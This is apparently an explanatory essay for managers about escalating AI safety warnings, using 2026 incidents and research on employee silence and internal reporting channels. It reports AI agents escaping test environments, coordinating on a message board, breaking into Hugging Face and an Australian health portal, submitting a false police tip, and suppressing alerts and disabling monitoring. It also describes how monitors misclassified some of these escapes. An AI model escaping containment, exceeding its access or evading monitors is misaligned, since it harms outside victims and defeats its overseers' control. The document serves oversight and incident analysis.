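If the team that saw the agents in May told nobody, the board should find out whether its members were afraid, thought reporting was useless, or saw nothing worth reporting. A message board for software agents may have looked more like a curiosity than a danger. If they did tell somebody, perhaps a project lead who was busy with a training run, encouraging staff to speak up would not fix the problem, because they had already spoken. The board could settle this in an afternoon by asking them what they saw, whom they told and what answer they got.

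On 27 June the warning did reach the on-call staff, who "advised" that the test could continue. That wording may mean that someone else had to make the decision, in which case the staff might have been unable to stop the test even if they had wanted to. Or they may have had full authority and underestimated the danger, which more authority would not have fixed. They might have judged differently if they had known that another team had seen agents reach the internet a month earlier.

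These people should not be judged too harshly. The agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face's servers, agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other odd things its staff saw that month. But anyone could tell that the agents were using the internet without permission, and the team did not need to understand why to know that the test environment was not working.

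### How staff and the company explain the failure

The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarises interviews by other outlets. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many evaluations at once, that staff sometimes struggled to follow the results, and that by default nobody monitored the system used for evaluations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples. Employees who spoke to Wired blamed pressure to ship products, and the researcher Boaz Barak called for a change of culture.

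One anonymous employee told TIME that models had broken out of their test environments before, and that "we always try to patch them". This may be the most useful explanation for a manager. If breakouts are routine, whichever engineer is on duty treats each one as a repair job and moves on once it is fixed, and no one tells a senior manager that the models keep trying to break out.

OpenAI says it already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not been running them on these tests. It also says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents, and that recognising it could require experts from several teams. This seems plausible, because a security engineer might see an outage and a stolen password, while an alignment researcher would be more interested in why the agents were helping each other.

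OpenAI later replayed the incident with its new monitors. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The result is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the monitors would perform, since OpenAI by then knew what to look for. The monitors also do not solve the problem of 27 June, when OpenAI had an alert and people investigated it, but the test continued.

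### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped.

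IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The state also claims that such testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. It wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

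Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, this figure comes from OpenAI, which told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing; the figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

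OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports and new safeguards since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has a point about the rest of the industry, since Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing. But this does not answer the allegation about ignored signs, because a company can have the same technical problem as its competitors and still handle its own warnings badly.

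No court has ruled on any of this. If the case continues, "ignored" may have to be distinguished from "missed". A company can ignore a sign only if somebody received it, but it may miss one because its staff had nowhere to send it. The difference could matter even more in a Delaware shareholder suit, where the test is bad faith. The state may also be able to find out whom the May team told. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents.

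California's complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It also lists 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders for defendants the state can identify later, but it does not accuse any manager by name. After a similar failure at a British bank, a regulator could pursue the senior manager responsible for testing as well as the bank. California is trying to change the company's conduct, and it may succeed without anyone learning who let the tests resume on 7 July.

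In its claim about misleading statements, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing was under strict control and constant oversight. A manager who approves such a statement needs to know about the escapes that engineers have been quietly patching. Otherwise, the company may mislead the public without anyone intending to.

### Faster detection in September

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that since OpenAI changed its rules in August, its monitors have aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

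On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements began, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was much faster than in the spring, when several weeks passed between the first sighting and any serious response.

But the model kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it did not, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Somebody eventually shut it down by hand. This is close to the failure in which a person hears a warning but has no power to act on it, though here the reviewer's power was unclear rather than absent. Expecting an automatic stop may have made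 things worse, because a person who believes software will stop a run has less reason to stop it themselves.

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a later review found the monitors had underrated some similar cases. In some of them, an agent had contacted an outside service but failed to get the information it was seeking. The alert system made the natural mistake of treating this as a failed attempt to get out, even though the agent had crossed the boundary.

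OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, which Fortune (2026) described as the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns. It then built Control Room, a central system that every research job needs permission from to get output from a model. An order to stop a model cuts off its output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks requests until it is working again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The system already covered frontier research when OpenAI announced it, and was due to cover the rest within days.

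Control Room fixes the mechanical part of September's problem by stopping a job in 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. On 20 September, that decision took much longer than 35 seconds.

### Two incidents that took months

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case in October along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

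OpenAI had a similar delay. On 18 June, one of its agents was looking for information about public spending on medicines and entered an Australian government health portal without authorisation. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. Officials said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data.

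The September incident is only partly fair evidence that OpenAI is much faster than Anthropic, because OpenAI's monitors were watching the run as it happened and the company had just been through the Hugging Face incident. In the Australian case, OpenAI was about as slow as Anthropic. Its improvement probably came more from live monitoring than from any difference between the two companies' cultures.

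The Australian case also shows why a company should measure separately how long it takes to discover a problem and how long it then takes to tell those affected. A better monitor might have shortened the first 54 days, but not the next 30, when people at OpenAI already knew. An escalation rule should therefore include a deadline for telling whoever the model has affected. Otherwise a company may spend weeks perfecting its account while the victim cannot protect itself.

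### Rules for passing a warning up

Suppose Leila is the senior manager for model testing at an AI company. She wants an observation like the one in May to reach her, or someone else who can stop a test, while the problem is still small.

Leila should start by listing what staff must report. OpenAI is developing a similar list of triggers, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security. Leila's list could say that staff must report any model that reaches or tries to reach the internet without permission. Including "tries" would avoid the mistake that OpenAI's alert system made in September. Staff should not have to explain the model's behaviour or provide evidence of harm to make a report.

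Writing a trigger in advance also makes it harder to argue about inconvenient results. According to Fortune, OpenAI paused development in the summer partly because its policy already committed it to doing so if a model presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Agreeing on such a rule would have been much harder after seeing which product it would delay.

Broad triggers will lead staff to report many harmless things. For example, a model that tries to download a missing file may only be following its instructions. Leila can reduce this burden by asking for two sentences and a link to the log instead of a form, and by removing any trigger that yields no useful reports for several months.

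Each report should go to one named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Leila might appoint Yusuf to receive reports about both safety and security, so that nobody has to decide which kind of problem they have found. He also keeps a log. At OpenAI, a person with this job might have noticed that the message board of 27 June was the same sort of thing a team had seen in May. But Yusuf can become a bottleneck, or get so used to false alarms that he misreads a real one. Somebody else should regularly check a sample of the reports he dismisses.

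Yusuf also needs a deadline, or a difficult report will sit in his queue while he waits for more information. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline makes sense for a model that may be breaking into something at that moment. For a developer's vague worry about a model that is not running, a day or two would be reasonable. The rule should also say what happens if the question is still open at the deadline. OpenAI's August rule handles this well because uncertainty leads to a pause, although some pauses will happen only because a harmless event was complicated to investigate.

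Leila should let the engineer on duty stop a test without her permission and justify it later. An engineer who stops a test in good faith and turns out to be wrong should face no penalty. Restarting a test should require written approval from Leila or another senior manager, after somebody has explained what happened or at least what will be different this time. OpenAI's responders took the affected service offline on 5 July, but its tests resumed two days later with the agents' cooperation still unexplained. With a rule like this, the company would at least have a record of who approved the restart and why.

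She should also rehearse. If OpenAI had staged a fake escape in August and timed how long it took to stop the run, it might have discovered that the automatic stop did not work and that reviewers were unsure of their authority. A rehearsal every few months would interrupt a few tests, but discovering these problems when a model really escapes would be much worse.

### How many false alarms to accept

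Suppose Leila's company does 10,000 test runs a week, and a model crosses a boundary in ten of them. Her monitors catch nine of the ten. They also wrongly flag 1% of the other runs, which makes about 100 false alarms. So Yusuf's team gets 109 alerts a week, and only one in twelve is real. Checking them takes about 55 hours, at half an hour each. If the team clears only four-fifths of the false alarms in time, the company will also pause about 20 runs a week unnecessarily.

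Whether this is a bad system depends on what its mistakes cost. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, *H* is the harm that a pause would prevent and *C* is the cost of pausing, a pause is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose a pause costs $5,000 in idle computers and lost time, while a real escape does $1 million of damage on average. Leila should then pause whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5%. The average alert has about an 8% chance of being real, so she should pause for it even though most such alerts are false alarms.

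If stopping a huge training run cost $200,000, an 8% chance of preventing $1 million in damage would no longer justify it, and the team would need to investigate further before pausing. Leila can therefore improve safety by making pauses cheaper, for example by saving a run's progress often so that it can resume from the same point. Managers may also give too much weight to the cost of idle computers, because they see that figure every month and the harm is much harder to estimate.

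This calculation leaves out some drawbacks. Reviewers who dismiss eleven false alerts for every real one may start dismissing them all. OpenAI also estimates that the monitors add 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity needs. OpenAI has not published how often it stops jobs or how many of its alerts are false, as CIOL notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has found a sensible balance.

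Monitoring systems cannot replace reports from people. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report in October that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In that situation, the only person who notices may be an employee who happens to read the logs.

### Answering the person who warned

If the team at OpenAI did report what it saw in May, its members may have assumed that somebody was dealing with it. They would have had no reason to raise it again in June, when a second warning could have been more persuasive. Leila can prevent this by requiring Yusuf to answer every report from a person within a few days. (Automated alerts need only an entry in the log.)

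For example, Yusuf might write: "We found four other agents doing this. We've blocked the route they used and let the test continue, because none of them got any further. Leila approved this on Tuesday. Please tell me directly if you see it again or think we're wrong." The developer now knows who decided and can point out that there were nine agents, not four.

Answering every report takes time, and because most will turn out to be harmless, Yusuf will be tempted to answer only the important ones. But a developer whose report is harmless today may see something serious next month. If the company gets 30 reports a week and each answer takes ten minutes, answering them all will take Yusuf five hours. Leila should count those hours as part of his job, and look at the unanswered reports herself.

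## Finding out whether developers feel able to object

Yusuf can only answer the concerns that developers report. If he receives 30 reports in a week, Leila cannot tell whether her developers had 32 concerns or 300, because nobody records the concerns that go unreported. She could survey them, but developers who are afraid to report a problem may also be afraid to say so.

Scholars studied this difficulty in offices, hospitals and governments long before language models existed, and a few have recently interviewed people who build AI. In 2026, staff at the leading AI companies also began criticising their employers in public, which gave outsiders a lot of new evidence that is easy to misread.

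### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

Managers tend to listen to people who might leave. An AI researcher with three job offers therefore has more influence than a colleague whose visa depends on the job. But someone who leaves gives up this influence, and the people who care most about quality are often the first to go.

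Hirschman also explained why people stay in organisations they think are doing harm. Employees who resigned from an AI company would still have to live in a world with its models, and they may reasonably think they can do more good by staying. Hirschman had in mind the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and did not resign. He drew on James Thomson, a former White House official, who described how President Johnson's administration tamed its doubters by giving them a recognised role. Johnson once greeted his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Moyers was free to object, but everyone knew what he would say and could discount it in advance.

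An AI company can easily do the same to the employee best known for raising concerns, without anyone intending to. A manager who often hears objections from the same two people should find out whether those objections ever change anything.

### Fear, futility and doubt

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken asked why employees throughout an organisation keep quiet about problems. They argued that many managers dislike criticism and assume that employees are self-interested, that managers know best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and seldom ask for feedback. Their employees talk to each other and come to agree that speaking up is dangerous and isn't worth the effort. When Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, 85% remembered at least one important issue that they had felt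 unable to raise with a boss.

Developers who stay silent because they fear punishment need a different remedy from those who expect to be ignored. A confidential hotline may help the first group, but it does nothing for the second. It may even make things worse, because people who report anonymously often never learn what happened to their report.

Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or asking a question that might sound stupid. Edmondson surveyed and observed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer discussed their errors and sought feedback more, and they performed better. The study covered only one company. Its findings were mostly correlations, so some teams may have felt safe because their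 work was going well. In earlier research on hospital wards, Edmondson found that better-led wards recorded *more* drug errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to report them.

These studies suggest that Leila should look at each team separately, since a good average can hide one team in which nobody dares to speak, and that she should not be reassured just because a team reports few concerns. But a team can feel safe to speak and still have no influence over a launch, so she needs to know about more than psychological safety.

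Developers of opaque systems can also stay silent because they are unsure whether anything is wrong. A developer in Dana's position, with eleven strange records and no explanation for them, may trust the manager completely and still say nothing.

Developers are also more afraid to raise a concern when they might be wrong, and they soon learn that it is futile if their manager always asks them to explain the mechanism behind it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, says AI workers long avoided speaking publicly because they were scared of seeming too alarmist, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. A rule against retaliation would not have reassured them much, because they feared embarrassment.

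| Reason for silence | What the developer thinks | What may help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | "The last person who objected lost their project" | A confidential route; proof that earlier objectors are doing well | A speech about openness |
| Futility | "They'll launch it anyway" | Changing a decision because of a warning, and telling people so | A hotline |
| Doubt | "It's odd, but I can't explain it" | Time to investigate with a colleague; a rule that reports need no explanation | A promise not to punish anyone |

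### Studies of people who build AI

Sanna Ali began asking technology companies' ethics staff in 2022 what happened when they found a problem. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Most of the ethics staff's colleagues were friendly and said they wanted to help, but the ethics staff had no authority to require anything, so they had to persuade one product team after another.

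Three features of the companies made this harder. Launch dates took priority over reviews. Companies rewarded staff for measurable results, and it is hard to measure a harm that didn't happen. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff had built. Those who kept pressing took considerable personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) reports that ethics staff sometimes asked to delay a launch and the manager in charge refused. Ali concluded that an ethics worker who approaches product teams as an equal "can simply be ignored". She preferred formal reviews early in a product's development, but warned that teams could turn these into a box-ticking exercise.

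The study probably missed some of the people with the most to say. The researchers contacted over 150 professionals, and many declined to take part because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants refused to be recorded.

In *It's about power*, David Widder and colleagues (2023) looked beyond ethics teams, collecting ethical concerns from 115 software engineers in a survey and interviewing 21 people. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry should exist. Engineers are often well paid and hard to replace, but many still could not get their concerns resolved. Some could not risk losing their jobs, and others worked for companies with strong incentives to carry on. The researchers concluded that teaching engineers to recognise ethical problems is not enough if they have no power to fix them.

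Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. They describe companies before AI agents were widely used, and ethics staff who worried about an unfair algorithm in 2022 had much less bargaining power than a frontier developer's researchers have today. The distinction between getting a friendly hearing and getting a decision changed is still useful.

*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, a larger and more recent survey, provides less evidence about objecting. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) questioned 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and through forums such as Reddit and LinkedIn. They asked mainly what people knew about AI ethics principles and how they applied them. Managers and requirements analysts were more active than others in building ethical guidelines into development,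 while software testers tended to know less about most of the principles. This is a little worrying, because testers are often the first to see a system fail.

Baldwin and colleagues also summarise earlier research more directly relevant to silence. A review of 38 papers found that many AI practitioners were unsure who was responsible for ethical failures, and that developers tended to shift responsibility to users or senior management. In a separate study of software developers, 25% of those from marginalised groups did not feel empowered to intervene when ethical problems arose.

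No frontier developer seems to have published a survey that asks a random sample of its staff whether they can object. Companies may run such surveys internally, and a board could ask to see them. Outsiders have to rely on petitions, resignations and conversations with reporters.

### What AI staff said in public in 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, staff from nearly a dozen companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. More than 1,100 people signed it, as Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and Anthropic publicly supported it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior scientists from rival companies, according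 to Fortune (2026).

The published list has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Nearly a quarter of all signatories (267) did not give their names, even though signing a petition that your own chief executive has signed is about as safe as dissent can be. Some of them may have wanted to avoid publicity, so this does not measure how many people fear their employers. But it suggests that a leader's approval is not enough to make everyone comfortable speaking openly.

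On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that, in posts that reached over 100 million people, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he also wrote that senior people who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

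Other staff quickly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also voiced their worries under their own names.

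Much of this was already common talk inside the companies. The Irish Times reports that one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." Six people at AI companies told the reporters that some workers were now urging top executives to pause development.

The same week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged staff who were thinking of leaving to consider what leverage they would have if they stayed. Hirschman asked much the same question about exit and voice. A coalition might reduce fear, because a company cannot easily punish 200 people at once. Comparing odd results could also help members with doubt, although confidentiality rules may prevent them from doing so across companies.

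A few weeks later David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken because it released systems and fixed problems as they appeared. In an NPR interview published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this approach had worked for chatbots, but agents needed redundancy like that at airports and nuclear power stations, where one tired person's mistake does not cause a disaster.

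In November more than two dozen sources told Axios about the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic over their unreleased models. Madison Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* that many employees no longer believed the most powerful of these models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who knew the possible consequences of releasing the models feared that the companies would put profit first.

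### How the companies responded

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it does not let its models become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had some evidence for this, having paused training twice since August and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*.

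Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might slow down even at a cost. It said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Leaders also publicly moved closer to their critics' views. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to the Hindustan Times article *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Four days after the resignation, he published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress. Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

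OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google probably began before Coxon resigned, so the resignation probably did not cause all of this. On the Tuesday after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The July petition and the Hugging Face attack itself may also have contributed.

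Executives' agreement with their staff also shows little until the company gives something up to act on it. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson suspected the companies of wanting protection from competitors. An executive can sincerely share the staff's fears and also benefit from saying so, which makes delayed training runs and withheld products much better evidence than essays.

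### Does public dissent mean that people can speak?

A defender of the companies could point out that Hubinger, while still employed, called a departing critic correct and said publicly that his employer had no plan. Few tobacco or oil companies would have tolerated this from a senior scientist. Staff had evidently been saying similar things to each other for months, and some took their concerns to executives.

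This is good evidence that a well-known alignment researcher at Anthropic can discuss extinction, but weaker evidence that a junior developer can ask for a delay the day before a release. Amodei largely shares Hubinger's worry, so Hubinger was not opposing anything his chief executive wanted to do at the time. A better test would be an objection to a particular product from someone whose manager badly wanted to launch it.

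Critics of the companies can reply that people go public when raising concerns internally has failed. Robinson's account supports this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in OpenAI's thinking, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. He describes futility more than fear. Robinson had a senior job and had helped write the company's safety rules, so if he felt unable to change its approach, more junior staff probably felt even less able to.

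Still, developers who can't change a whole company's philosophy may be able to stop a dangerous release. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that researchers' concerns could sometimes affect a launch at OpenAI in the same month that Robinson found its culture so hard to change. Poor test results also counted against that model, so outsiders can't tell how much the researchers' objections mattered.

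Coxon's resignation is harder to fit into either account. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later. He described his decision to leave as "mostly a gradual emotional thing", rather than a response to one rejected warning. He also rejected the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets.

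His complaint was mainly about the race between companies, which no manager at Anthropic could have ended by listening better. The engineers Widder and colleagues studied had the same range of concerns, from bugs to whether an industry should exist. A senior manager should separate these kinds of concern. A developer who says "We should not be building this at all" deserves an honest answer from the top of the company, but the manager learns little from that objection about whether developers can report that a particular agent is falsifying its records.

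The companies' own staff therefore give some support to both sides. In 2026, many people at Anthropic and OpenAI could apparently discuss catastrophic risk quite freely, at least with each other, but there is much less evidence that their objections often changed decisions.

### Who is missing from the public testimony

People who resign publicly or talk to reporters are not a random sample of staff. Suppose two companies each employ 2,000 developers. At the first, 800 developers feel ignored and 1% of them talk to a reporter. At the second, only 40 feel ignored, but 20% of them talk because they are angrier or braver. Eight people talk at each company, so the two look equally troubled to a reader, although the problem is 20 times as common at the first. At a third company, nobody might talk because everyone is terrified.

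Press reports also tend to overrepresent worried employees, because reporters investigating safety fears look for people who have them and contented employees have little reason to reply. Even two dozen sources cannot show what most staff at companies with thousands of employees think. Some of Axios's sources may also have been outsiders who knew about the debates.

The bias can also run the other way, because contracts, unvested shares and fear keep some critics quiet. In 2024, according to VentureBeat, a group of current and former AI staff wrote that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns and that some of them feared retaliation. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI, but giving up the Anthropic shares makes his sincerity more credible. It doesn't make his forecast more accurate or his views more typical.

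Testimony is much better at showing that something happened than at showing how common it is. If three people who were in the room say that a manager dismissed a warning without reading it, a board should take this seriously even if they are the only three unhappy people in the company. The board should be more sceptical of a claim that "everyone" is afraid. Very general statements are hard to use as evidence either that something happened or that it is common. For example, Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team earlier in 2026, wrote of seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

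Internal surveys have the opposite selection problem, because they reach only the people who stayed. If five members of a team of 20 feel ignored and all five resign, the next survey will show that everyone feels heard, even though the manager has not changed. Leila should also survey people who left in the past year and, ideally, those who moved to another team.

### Asking developers without frightening them

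Leila should choose which developers to ask at random instead of inviting volunteers, and someone outside their line of management should do the asking. It also helps to ask about specific events, because developers can easily give a polite yes to "Do you feel comfortable raising concerns?" A question such as "When did you last see something in a model that bothered you, and what did you do next?" is harder to answer with a stock phrase.

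Many developers will never have had a serious concern, so the interviewer can describe a hypothetical one: "It's Thursday, the launch is tomorrow, and you find six transcripts that look wrong. You can't explain them. Whom would you tell, and what would happen?" If developers say they would wait until they understood the transcripts, they are holding back because they are unsure. If they would tell a friend but not the manager, they may be afraid to object. Those who laugh and say the launch would go ahead have probably learned that objecting changes nothing.

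Developers who are really afraid may not answer honestly even in a confidential interview. Statisticians have a partial solution, called randomised response. Each developer privately tosses a coin before answering the question, "Have you kept a safety concern about a model to yourself this year?" Those who toss heads say yes whatever the truth is, and those who toss tails answer honestly. Nobody can then tell whether a particular developer said yes because of the coin or because it was true.

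If *p* is the true share of developers who kept quiet, the expected share of yes answers is ½ + *p*/2, so the estimate of *p* is twice the share of yes answers, minus one. If 116 of 200 developers (58%) say yes, the estimate is 16%. The coin adds a lot of noise, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. With 2,000 developers it would be about four points. The method is useful for a large company but not for a team of eight, and it works only if developers trust the coin and follow the instructions.

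### Permission to speak and power to change a decision

Developers have permission to object if they can do so without suffering for it, and power if a good objection can change what the company does. They can have one without the other. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against the Vietnam War for years, and the government let him speak but kept escalating the war. An engineer at an AI company may be able to stop a training run with one command but never dare to, because the last person who did lost a bonus.

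Developers have enough power if someone with authority considers their objections early enough to act on them and sometimes changes a decision as a result. Owen, for example, lost his argument with Marta, but his objection still changed how she released the model. Developers don't each need a veto, because many objections are wrong and a company that gave every developer one would release almost nothing.

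A manager, board member or regulator could ask these questions, and should put them to developers and managers separately:

| Question | What it tests | Convincing answer | Unconvincing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who last objected to something their manager wanted, and where are they now? | Permission | A name, and the person says they were treated well | "We have a very open culture" |
| When did someone last report a problem they couldn't explain? | Permission, despite doubt | A recent example that turned out to be harmless, with no ill effects for the reporter | "People bring us solid findings" |
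| Would you object in front of the executive who wants the launch? | Permission | Junior developers describe having done it | Only famous researchers have done it |
| Which decision changed because a developer objected? | Power | The plan before the objection, the plan after it, and what the change cost | "We took the feedback on board" |
| How long before the launch do developers see the plan? | Power | Early enough to run more tests | The day before, for information |
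| What happens if the manager says no? | Power | Written reasons and someone else to ask, with an example | "They can always come back to me" |

The most useful question is probably whether a developer's objection has ever changed a decision, because an invented answer is easy to catch. If a manager says that an objection delayed a launch by three weeks, the old schedule should still exist, and the developer who objected should remember the delay. Minor changes count for less. A company that rewrites a sentence in its safety report after every complaint, but has never moved a date or dropped a feature, has shown only that developers can influence the report's wording.

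If developers changed no decisions that year by objecting, they may be powerless, or they may have had no good objections. Someone independent should then read a few of the failed objections and judge whether a sensible manager could have rejected them.

Suppose an outside interviewer does all this for Leila. Of 24 developers chosen at random, 21 say they would tell their manager about an odd result, and several name colleagues who did so and later got promoted. But only five can think of a decision that changed because a developer objected, and all five name the same one, a two-day delay 18 months ago. Four of the six people who left that year say they had stopped raising concerns because nothing came of them.

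Leila's developers are mostly free to speak, so a new confidential hotline would not help much. She should take the last ten objections she overruled, review them with the people who raised them, and ask whether any should have changed her mind.

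## Setting up and testing an internal channel

Of the 24 developers interviewed for Leila, three would not have told their manager about an odd result. If the same is true across the company's 2,000 developers, about 250 people need somebody else to tell. An internal channel gives them a formal way to raise a concern inside the company but outside their own line of management.

Suppose Nadia is one of the 250. Two weeks before a launch, her team's model fails 14 safety tests. The team retrains it on those 14 conversations, runs the same tests again and reports that it passed them all. Nadia thinks the model has only learned the answers to those tests. When she says so in a meeting, her manager tells her to stop looking for trouble. She could write to Yusuf, but his list of triggers covers models that misbehave, and this one now appears to behave well.

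### What people may report, and who may report it

Many company hotlines accept only reports of misconduct, meaning a breach of the law or company rules. Nadia's team may have broken neither. A channel for AI safety has to accept reports of danger even when no rule has been broken, because the rules for testing models are new and incomplete.

Because the channel is this broad, some people will use it to argue that the company should not build such models at all, and no investigator can settle that. The company can ask each reporter what harm might follow and which decision they want someone to reconsider, both of which Nadia can answer in a sentence.

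Reporters should need an honest and reasonable belief, not proof. The company can still punish someone who knowingly invents a report.

The channel should also be open to contractors, outside testers and former employees. Contractors are easy to punish quietly because the company can decline to renew their contracts. Former employees have less to fear and often know why others left. Some will have grudges, and their knowledge goes out of date, but an investigator can allow for both.

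### Who should receive reports

No recipient is ideal:

| Recipient | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Legal department | Knows the law and can protect confidential material | Has to defend the company if the reporter later sues |
| Compliance department | Has experience of handling reports discreetly | Can seldom judge a technical claim; usually answers to an executive |
| Senior safety officer | Understands the claim and may be able to stop a release | May have approved the decision in question |
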